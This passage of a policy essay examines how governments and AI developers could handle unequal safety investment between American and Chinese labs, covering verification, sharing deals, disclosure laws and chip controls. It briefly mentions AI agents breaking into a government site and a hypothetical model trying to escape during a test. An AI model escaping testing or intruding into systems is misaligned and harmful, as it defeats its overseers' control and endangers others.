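Developers comparing staff or computing power would also have to decide whether to compare totals or shares. Suppose an American developer has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, and a Chinese developer has 200, 30 of them working on safety. The Chinese developer assigns a larger share of its researchers to safety, 15 per cent against 10, but probably produces less safety research for the American developer to use. The two might also disagree about which staff count as safety staff. A Chinese developer could include people who check answers for politically sensitive content, which few Americans would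 call safety work.

It is easier to measure how much computing power a developer uses than to determine what it is used for, because the same training run can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to write better software. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) expect that the two countries would verify AI commitments mainly by tracking computing power. They suggest learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions on each other's territory. But an auditor who wants to know what a data centre is used for has to look at a company's most valuable work.

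An audit would also reveal how strong each side is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a country may invest too much in capability if it overestimates its rival, and that a country that learns it is far behind may drop out of the race. Disclosure lowers the risk in both cases, but in a close race it could make both sides hurry.

Outside tests seem the best basis for matching, because they measure how a model behaves, which is what a rival has reason to fear. Each side could promise to let a tester acceptable to both examine every flagship model before release. Parts of this already exist in China, where Concordia AI and Fangcun AI have tested DeepSeek's models. Tests are still a poor measure of spending, because a company that copied a good safeguard cheaply could score as well as the company that invented it. That matters to people who object to unfairness, but much less to those worried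 about accidents.

### Knowledge in return for restraint

A country that leads in AI might want its rival's restraint more than its rival's research. Stafford and Trager propose a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. They call it "the IAEA Solution", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

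In one model, two states decide in every period whether to do research. Research costs money and can produce a discovery, but it can also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the one that leads to "transformative AI", which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts its own research, the deal ends and both go back to racing. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without having to research it, and the leader is certain to finish first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

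The leader keeps its word because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again. If the leader paid cash instead, it might pull further ahead each year until the laggard could no longer credibly threaten to race, and then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money, although Stafford and Trager also find cases in which cash works.

The size of the gap between two states can determine whether a sharing deal is possible. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep to the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather race. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather stop sharing, since the leader will probably win anyway. High stakes make a deal easier in this model. When Stafford and Trager reduce the loser's penalty from 4 to 1, the leader has less to fear from a race and won't share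 at any gap.

A deal of this kind also requires discoveries to come quickly, so that there is plenty to share, but each must have only a small chance of ending the race. Ordinary discoveries must be moderately valuable. If they are worth very little, a developer that is far behind gives up without a deal, and if they are worth too much, developers race however large the gap between them.

After meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, President Trump reasoned much like the leader in the model whose rival is far behind. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Recent estimates put the gap at three to eight months, which would give him more reason to make a deal. But the model measures the gap in discoveries,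 and nobody knows how many discoveries correspond to a month.

Reciprocal disclosure doesn't require perfect monitoring. The laggard could do research in secret, but it wouldn't gain from this if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely enough or harmful enough. If the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, the leader can agree to share on a schedule, such as one piece of knowledge every six months. This arrangement is fragile, because a leader that has been unlucky in its research may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

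The nuclear precedent is encouraging but disputed. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected that they would get nothing in return, and American intelligence had judged that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers added promises of help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could make them.

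The United States' protection of its allies also helps explain that number. Stafford and Trager acknowledge a historian's objection that the United States had not committed to helping countries that joined. Some studies also suggest that civilian help makes a country more likely to seek weapons. One of them found that countries which sign the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme, so the treaty's restraints may work better than its sharing.

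AI fits the bargain less well than nuclear power does. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but the same AI research can improve both office assistants and hacking tools. Stafford and Trager's model also deals mostly with knowledge about capabilities and leaves out investment in safety. Above all, the bargain requires the laggard to stop competing for the main prize. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot show no sign of accepting that, and offering them American safety papers they can already read wouldn't persuade them.

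A more modest trade seems possible. A Chinese developer might agree not to release the weights of any model that passes a certain threshold for cyberattack capability, in return for private test data, help with running the tests and early warning of new jailbreaks. A release would be public, so the American side would notice a breach within hours. But a single breach could do great harm, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

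### Virus samples in return for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run a reciprocal exchange for 15 years. In late 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to WHO's network of laboratories. Indonesia asserted rights over viruses found on its territory and complained of unequal access to vaccines, according to *Navigating the policy landscape* (Geng and Yu, 2026). It could not recall the samples it had already sent, just as a developer cannot recall a published paper, but flu viruses keep changing, so WHO still needed new ones.

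WHO's member states settled on a compromise, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in 2011. It covers only flu viruses that could cause a human pandemic, and it works in three steps:

1. Countries send virus samples to the laboratory network, which passes them between its members under a standard contract.
2. A company or research institute outside the network that wants samples signs a binding contract with WHO. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that vaccine makers typically promise WHO at least 10 per cent of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic, or reserve that much for it at affordable prices. Others can offer drugs, and *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* adds royalty-free licences to the list.
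3. Manufacturers that use the network also pay WHO a contribution every year, which helps countries to prepare.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the contributions have raised $350 million and supported 86 countries. WHO has signed more than 100 contracts with outside users and secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. AMSA International's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) counts 19 contracts with manufacturers, eight of them signed in 2025, and more than 900 million promised doses of vaccine.

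WHO has already received the money, but companies have only promised the vaccines. The world hasn't had a flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, or whether the governments of the countries where they manufacture would let them. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts about WHO's strength as a negotiator.

The biggest gap in the framework concerns information. Its contracts cover physical samples, but scientists can now read a virus's genetic sequence and email it, and Geng and Yu note that sequence data don't automatically carry the same obligations. A company that can design a vaccine from a public sequence has less need to sign a contract. Publishing a safety paper similarly gives readers the useful part without an agreement. The framework also doesn't oblige countries to send samples, and national approval procedures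 can delay shipments.

Extending the exchange to other diseases has proved difficult. In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a wider Pandemic Agreement that promises rapid sharing of samples and benefits, but they left the details to an annex. The Microbiologist reported in 2026 that negotiators still had to settle several hard issues and would meet again in September. National rules also complicate sharing. Geng and Yu found that 93 of the United Nations' 193 members had binding rules on access to pathogens, which differ on whether they cover genetic sequences.

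An institute could keep a private collection of tests for dangerous AI abilities and offer it to developers in any country. Before getting access, a developer would sign a contract to report its results and any serious flaw it found. A developer that broke the contract would keep the tests it had but would not receive the next edition. The contract would also need to cover detailed descriptions of the tests, because otherwise developers could rebuild the tests from the descriptions without agreeing to report anything.

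The WHO can act as a go-between because nearly every country belongs to it. AI has no equivalent that both Washington and Beijing accept. Xi Jinping has promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, which he said would help make AI a "public good for the international community". Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* notes that the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

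### Scientists and government institutes

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed limits on AI systems, including that no system should copy itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Singapore Consensus is a shared list of research priorities that followed a 2025 conference with participants from China and the United States. It covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, build systems people can trust, and control them once they are in use.

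These meetings mostly produce public statements, which neither side can withhold from the other. The meetings' main value for reciprocal exchange may be that researchers get to know each other. Ding's nuclear cases suggest that engineers without such contacts struggle to pass on anything complicated.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have more to exchange, since they run joint tests and can share unpublished methods. China was not a founding member. Including a Chinese institute in a test of an open-weight model would be an easy way to start, because everyone already has the model and the testers would mainly be comparing their methods. The results would also show whether each side's testers find the same flaws, which both sides would need to know before relying on each other's reports.

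### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments went into their September 2026 summit blaming each other. ABC News reports that the United States had accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, while China accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly. When Amodei called for both a slowdown and continued limits on chip sales to China, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the need for cooperation was growing.

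At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry said they had also established a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House described the results similarly, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

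The incident channel could be valuable because an accident caused by an AI agent can look like a deliberate attack. The Straits Times cites Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that it wasn't under attack if an agent accidentally broke into sensitive infrastructure. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government site. If the next site were Chinese, a prompt call from Washington would be very useful for explaining that the break-in was an accident.

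The American and Chinese governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. If an American agent disrupts a Chinese power company, Beijing will probably find out whether or not Washington reports it, so silence is risky. If a Chinese model tries to escape during a test in Shanghai and fails, Washington may never hear of it. Near misses like that are often the most useful incidents to learn from, but they are the easiest to hide. An exchange of incident reports would probably have to begin with incidents that cross a border and add near misses later, perhaps with outside testers who could confirm them.

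Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider exchange in November, saying that the governments expected to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues rated best practices as the safest material for rivals to share. They also give each side little to bargain with, since companies and institutes have already published many of them. Each side would have more to lose by sharing the private test questions and the people who know how to use them.

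Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their governments emphasised different things afterwards:

- The American account came mainly from remarks to the press. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations.
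- The Chinese account came from an official summary and state media. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the summary promised greater cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

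The accounts are compatible, and neither mentions an exchange of safety research. It isn't clear whether the dialogue planned for November met separately from the leaders. Thorbecke had hoped for more and called the military principle the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation between the two countries.

According to The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. This is compatible with Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is far ahead may refuse to share, because a hotline doesn't reduce the lead. Trump can welcome one and still refuse to "open it up". Chan thought that a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the near future.

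Disputes over other subjects could end the exchange. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures, and analysts told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that it was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If each government sees a 30 per cent chance in any month that a quarrel over trade or Taiwan will stop the exchange, the weight it gives the next month relative to the current one can't exceed 0.7. With the costs and benefits used earlier, a weight of 0.7 is barely enough to keep an exchange going when cheating takes three months to notice.

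A political dispute could interrupt an exchange of AI safety information, as one did with the military hotline between China and the United States. Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and agreed to reopen it only in November 2023. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that contacts remained limited even then, although officers from both countries held the first meeting of a new crisis-communication group on 2 and 3 November 2026. A country can reasonably withhold test data from a partner that stops sharing its own, but governments would do better to keep exchanging incident warnings whatever happens to the rest of the exchange, because cutting them off endangers both countries.

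Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that self-improving AI systems will require international cooperation to keep everyone safe, and Thorbecke thinks researchers and companies could find ways to share information without a treaty. Z.ai and an American developer could each run their own safety tests on the other's public models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and publish the results on the same day. If both found this useful, they could next swap a small set of private test questions, and stop if one side's questions turned out to be worthless.

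## Government policies on unequal safety investment

Governments can do more than developers about a foreign competitor that spends little on safety. They can pay for safety research, require every company that sells in their market to meet the same standard, or refuse to buy from companies that don't. They can also try to limit the competitor's access to published work, slow the competitor down in other ways, or help it use existing safety research. These options can be compared by whether they make the competitor do more for safety, how much they burden the publisher, whether a government can enforce them abroad, and whether they slow the spread of safety methods.

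### Public funding

A government grant can make it worthwhile for a developer to build a safety method that none would pay for alone. In the earlier example of a $10 million method worth $8 million to each of two developers, a grant of slightly more than $2 million would persuade one of them to build it. If the grant requires publication, both benefit. But governments can't tell how much a method is worth to a company. If it is worth $12 million to the company that receives the grant, the company would have paid for it anyway.

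The American government spends little on its main AI testing centre, CAISI. According to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave $55 million to AI research and measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including $10 million for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that this was the same as in the two previous years. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. Other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, also fund some safety research.

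Besides money, CAISI has problems with staffing and publication. The president's science adviser told Congress that the specialists it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that in November it still had no permanent leader and wasn't publishing its research. Taxpayers are therefore funding safety research that most developers, American or foreign, can't use.

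Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave UK AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spreads this money over the same four years, the institute's budget will be 50% larger than planned.

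The European Union funds AI research mostly through its general science programme, Horizon Europe. In 2025 the European Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million for help testing models for risks such as biological misuse and loss of control. China pays for safety research through state-backed laboratories and universities, and doesn't appear to publish a separate budget for it.

UK AISI spends most of its budget on its own work, but it also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million fund, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first 60 grants. The average grant was about £450,000, enough for theory or a modest experiment but not for building a safeguard into a commercial product. UK AISI's *The Alignment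 Project* says that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

The Alignment Project shows that competitors will sometimes pay into a common fund. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI support it, but Google and the Chinese developers do not. A government that wanted everyone to contribute could charge every developer a small share of its AI sales in the country and refund whatever it spent on published safety research. A foreign company that sold there would then have to do the research or help pay for it. The levy would miss developers that give their models away, including much of the Chinese competition.

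### The same duties for every developer

Disclosure laws address the unfairness more directly because they can require the lagging developer to do some of the work the publisher already does.

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and a foreign company must usually appoint a representative in the EU. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork requirements unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of any model that poses systemic risk must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

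A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a safety framework and a report on each model, and send both to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps assess or reduce systemic risks. The law separately requires a public summary of the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter, while Meta refused. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. The law's duties still apply to companies that haven't signed.

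Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. With each new model above that threshold, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The law has no exemption for foreign companies or open-weight models.

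New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes it and the other two as transparency laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Anthropic supported all three.

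China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including those from foreign companies. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The public can see a list of registered services but not their test results. The rules apply to a developer's own chatbot, but a company that only releases weights for others to download seems to fall largely outside them. The rules also have little effect on American developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China.

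China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is non-binding guidance. Version 2.0, from 2025, already listed loss of control, help with weapons and the misuse of open-source models among the risks. The framework covers the right subjects but doesn't require companies to publish anything. The government has been planning a comprehensive AI law since 2023. Such a law could make parts of the framework mandatory, and its effect on foreign competitors would depend on whether it covered released weights and made any test results public.

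| Rules | Foreign developers | Open-weight models | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Covered if they put a model on the EU market | Covered, with fewer duties below the systemic-risk level | A summary of training data, and sometimes summaries of the safety framework and model report |
| California SB 53 | No exemption | No exemption | Safety framework and a report with each new model |
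| New York RAISE Act | Covered if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | No exemption | Safety procedures |
| China's generative AI rules | Covered if they serve the public in mainland China | The developer's own service, but largely not the weights | A list of registered services |

The thresholds may let many Chinese models through. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations for each active parameter and each token. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

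$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That amount of computing is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models probably took more, and the Commission can decide that a smaller model poses systemic risk. But a threshold based on computing favours developers that get strong results from few chips, as the chip shortage has forced Chinese companies to do. Distillation makes this worse by letting a developer copy some of a large model's abilities with much less computing. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 dealt with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

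Enforcement is easiest against a company with customers, offices or money in the market. California could sue Alibaba more easily than a Chinese start-up that only uploads weights to a website. The European Commission's guidelines partly address this problem in the EU. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the developer's duties. A European company might then prefer a model whose developer has done the required tests.

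These laws cost the publisher little, since it already does most of what they require. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, estimated that mandatory testing before release would cost less than 0.5 per cent of the upfront cost of training, or under $5 million for a $1 billion model. The group favours such rules, and its estimate is a few years old. A developer that has never tested its models would also have to hire and train a team.

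Amodei now wants governments to go further and require outside tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated AI research that could make those risks grow faster. The government could block a model that failed. But he writes that in Anthropic's own voluntary policies, a fixed list of requirements can put 95 per cent of the effort into items that turn out to matter very little. A foreign developer forced to follow a bad list would spend more on safety without becoming much safer, so lawmakers would do better to specify the risks and let testers update the tests.

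### Market access and procurement

A government can also bar its agencies from buying or using an AI model unless the developer has published a safety report and let an approved tester examine the model. This is quicker than passing a general law, because a government can change its own purchasing rules without regulating anyone else. The rule would also cover open-weight models, since an agency needs evidence about a model whether or not it pays for a licence. It would put little pressure on developers that don't expect to win government contracts, which in the United States probably includes most Chinese developers.

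Making all sales depend on safety evidence would put more pressure on developers that invest less in safety, but governments could easily misuse such a rule to protect local companies. Several governments have barred DeepSeek from official devices, mostly over data and security concerns. A rule that admitted any company that passed would give DeepSeek a reason to improve its safety tests, which these bans don't because better results wouldn't lift them.

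One way to detect protectionism disguised as safety policy is to check how a rule treats a domestic company with the same record. If an American purchasing rule excluded DeepSeek for poor safety practices but allowed xAI, which has the same failing grade from the Future of Life Institute, it would be hard to defend as a safety rule. World Trade Organization rules prohibit technical standards for goods that restrict trade more than necessary, with exceptions for national security, but it is unclear how well these rules fit AI models. China hasn't joined the organisation's procurement agreement, so the governments that have joined are largely free to exclude Chinese bidders.

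A fair rule also needs a tester that both sides trust, and the American centre, CAISI, is poorly placed to be one. Transformer describes the decision to block two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect. If an American company can't be sure that technical evidence will decide its case, a Chinese company has even less reason to invest in producing it.

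### Restricting publication

American export controls apply to information as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company may need a licence to send technical data abroad, or to show it to a foreign national in the United States. Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the rules extend to software, source code and technical data that isn't public.

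US export controls exempt published information, which is information its owner has made available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. They also exempt fundamental research, which is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. Anthropic therefore needed no licence to publish its papers on Constitutional Classifiers, even though engineers in China could read them the same day.

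Because US export regulations exempt published information, an American developer can publish its private test questions without asking anyone, but may need a licence to give them to a single Chinese company. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List, so sending the company anything covered by the regulations generally requires a licence. An American developer would therefore probably have to ask the Commerce Department before swapping unpublished test questions with Z.ai.

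To restrict safety papers, the government would have to remove the exemption for some of them. It would need to define the research it wanted to control, which would be difficult for methods like RLHF that serve both safety and capabilities, and find officials who could review papers and issue licences before publication. This would reverse a 1985 policy in which President Reagan directed that fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government classify whatever it had to protect.

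US courts might not allow the government to require a licence to publish papers that explain how to make AI safer. Such a requirement would be at least as hard to justify as the one that once applied to publishing encryption code, which the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein challenged in the 1990s. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the encryption requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules soon afterwards, so the question remains partly open.

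The directive against Anthropic in June 2026 gives some idea of the practical difficulties. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Two weeks later the department restored access for those employees and selected organisations, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). It lifted the controls altogether on 30 June.

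That order concerned access to models, but a similar control on safety research would cause the same problem in laboratories. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had earned their undergraduate degrees in China than in the United States. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the rules on foreign nationals don't cover. But some of the people who invented a safeguard could still need a licence to keep working on it.

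American licensing restrictions would also leave much safety research available to competitors, because British, Canadian and Chinese researchers would go on publishing. The restrictions wouldn't make competitors spend more on safety, except perhaps by forcing them to repeat the withheld research. Small companies and academics would lose access to that research too. A government worried about a particular result, such as a test that also shows how to carry out an attack, can classify the work it funds and ask companies to withhold theirs, without changing the rules for the whole field.

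### Keeping a lead first

Anthropic proposes slowing the competitor without restricting safety papers. In May 2026, the company argued that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) had already told a Senate subcommittee on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking machines is the most significant factor the United States can control.

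Anthropic gives two reasons why a larger lead would help safety. First, when rivals are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Second, a leading country has more influence over others, so Anthropic thinks talks with China are most likely to be productive when the American advantage is large. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, which would give them an incentive to do so.

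The argument about pressure fits the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the two sides. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If chip controls double the lead to 0.4 and enmity doesn't change, the safety level rises to 1, which is complete safety. But if the controls also double enmity to 0.8, the safety level stays at 0.5, and if they raise enmity to 1, it falls to 0.4. The model can't show how much enmity chip controls create, but it shows why a bigger lead isn't enough by itself to make the leader safer.

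Critics of this approach think it damages the relationship any later agreement would need. RAND made a related point more than a year before Anthropic's paper, arguing that later cooperation may depend on contact between experts now. It suggested starting with subjects that give away little technology, such as risk management and incident reporting. If the United States waits until it has a lead of one or two years, the people negotiating an agreement may hardly know each other. Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts in the meantime, so the two positions are compatible in principle, but a government trying to cut off a country's supply of chips may find it hard to get that country's engineers to explain their safety problems.

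The other objection is that the policy gives China little reason to reciprocate. Chhabra told the subcommittee that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". If Chinese leaders believe this will be American policy whatever they do, they gain nothing by offering safety measures. Amodei's coalition offers them something, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and Beijing would probably take that as a demand to change how it governs. A narrower offer, such as easing one control in return for independent testing before any weights are released, would give China a clearer reason to cooperate. Anthropic would probably object that the United States can't take chips back if China later breaks its promise.

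Anthropic offers no historical case in which a larger lead produced better safety cooperation, and the nuclear record is mixed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. In 1962 the United States was well ahead in missiles when it described its weapon locks to Soviet scientists. The first agreement to limit both sides' long-range missiles came only in 1972, when the two countries were roughly equal. These few cases suggest that a country with a large lead can easily help its rival with safety but may struggle to get that rival to accept limits.

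Recent events count against the strongest claims on both sides, because chip controls haven't prevented talks between Washington and Beijing, and the talks didn't have to wait for a 12-month American lead. The two governments agreed on their AI incident channel while the controls were in place and the American lead was only three to eight months, and Trump and Xi met again days after the United States tightened the controls. But the governments have agreed on little so far, and they might have agreed on more without the dispute over chips.

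The effect of a chip shortage on a Chinese developer's safety work is also unclear. A company with less computing power will build weaker models, which are usually less dangerous. It will also have less capacity for testing and classifiers, and may cut them first because customers don't notice them. Chip controls may therefore reduce the danger from Chinese models while widening the gap in safety investment. One clear advantage they have over restricting publication is that safety papers stay available to everyone.

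### Helping rivals adopt safety methods

The most direct way to get a safety method adopted is to make it cheap to use. A publisher or a government could release a finished classifier instead of a paper about one, along with the training data and instructions in Chinese, and provide a few engineers to answer questions. In the earlier example of a safeguard copied from a paper, ready-made tools could save the competitor much of the $5 million it spent building the safeguard into its products, but they would do less to reduce the running costs.

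Suppose a government spends $4 million on tools and support for a foreign developer, and there is a 25 per cent chance that the developer adopts them. If it does, its products improve a little, which costs domestic companies $10 million in lost business. The expected cost is then

$$4 + 0.25 \times 10 = 6.5 \text{ million dollars}$$

If a serious failure of the developer's system would do the government's own country $10 billion of harm, the help pays for itself when adoption lowers the chance of failure by at least

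$$\frac{6.5}{0.25 \times 10{,}000} = 0.0026$$

or about a quarter of a percentage point. That is the net fall, after any crowding out and risk compensation. If the harm were only $100 million, the chance of failure would have to fall by 26 percentage points, and the help would almost certainly be a waste of money. Assistance therefore makes sense for the most serious risks and not for everyday problems such as rude chatbots.

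These numbers are also a reason for the government to pay. A company that helps a rival bears the competitive loss alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Congress took this view after the Soviet collapse, when it paid to secure Russian weapons.

The type of help matters as much as the amount. Foreign developers will be less suspicious of open code they can inspect and run themselves than of an American service. A classifier doesn't protect downloaded copies of a model, so developers of open-weight models also need a different safeguard. Researchers from EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford found in 2025 that removing dangerous biological material from a model's training data made it much harder for users to restore that knowledge later. Tencent limited Hy4's cyber training in a similar way. A ready-made training-data filter could be a good thing to give away, because the protection stays in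 the downloaded model and does little to make it more capable.

Some obstacles are political or legal. Hands-on help to a company on the US Entity List could require a licence, and Anthropic refuses to sell its models to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms. A British or Singaporean institute might find it easier to provide the support. No government can force a developer to accept it, and free tools won't persuade a company that sees no reason to make its models safer. The tools reduce the cost of doing so, but they would be most useful alongside a disclosure law that gives developers a reason to act.

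### The options compared

| Policy | Does it raise the lagging developer's safety effort? | What does it cost the publisher? | Can a government enforce it abroad? | Does it slow the spread of safety methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Not directly, and it may reduce it | Nothing, and it may cover part of the cost | Not needed, though a levy could reach foreign sellers | No, if the results are public |
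| Equal disclosure and testing duties | Yes, for developers above the thresholds | Little, if it already tests and reports | Against companies with business in the market, but poorly against those that only upload weights | No |
| Conditions on procurement and sales | Yes, if developers want the customers and believe the test is fair | Little, unless other countries retaliate | Only by shutting a developer out of the market | No |
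| Restricting publication | Hardly | A lot, in delays, lost staff and lost outside checks | No, since other countries keep publishing | Yes, for everyone |
| Keeping a lead first | Unclear, and it may leave less computing for safety | Little in research, but some lost sales for chip makers | Partly, because of smuggling and remote access | Not directly, but it may hinder working contact |
| Helping rivals adopt | Yes, if they accept the help | Some competitive loss, and the cost of support unless the government pays | No, because it is voluntary | No, it speeds it up |
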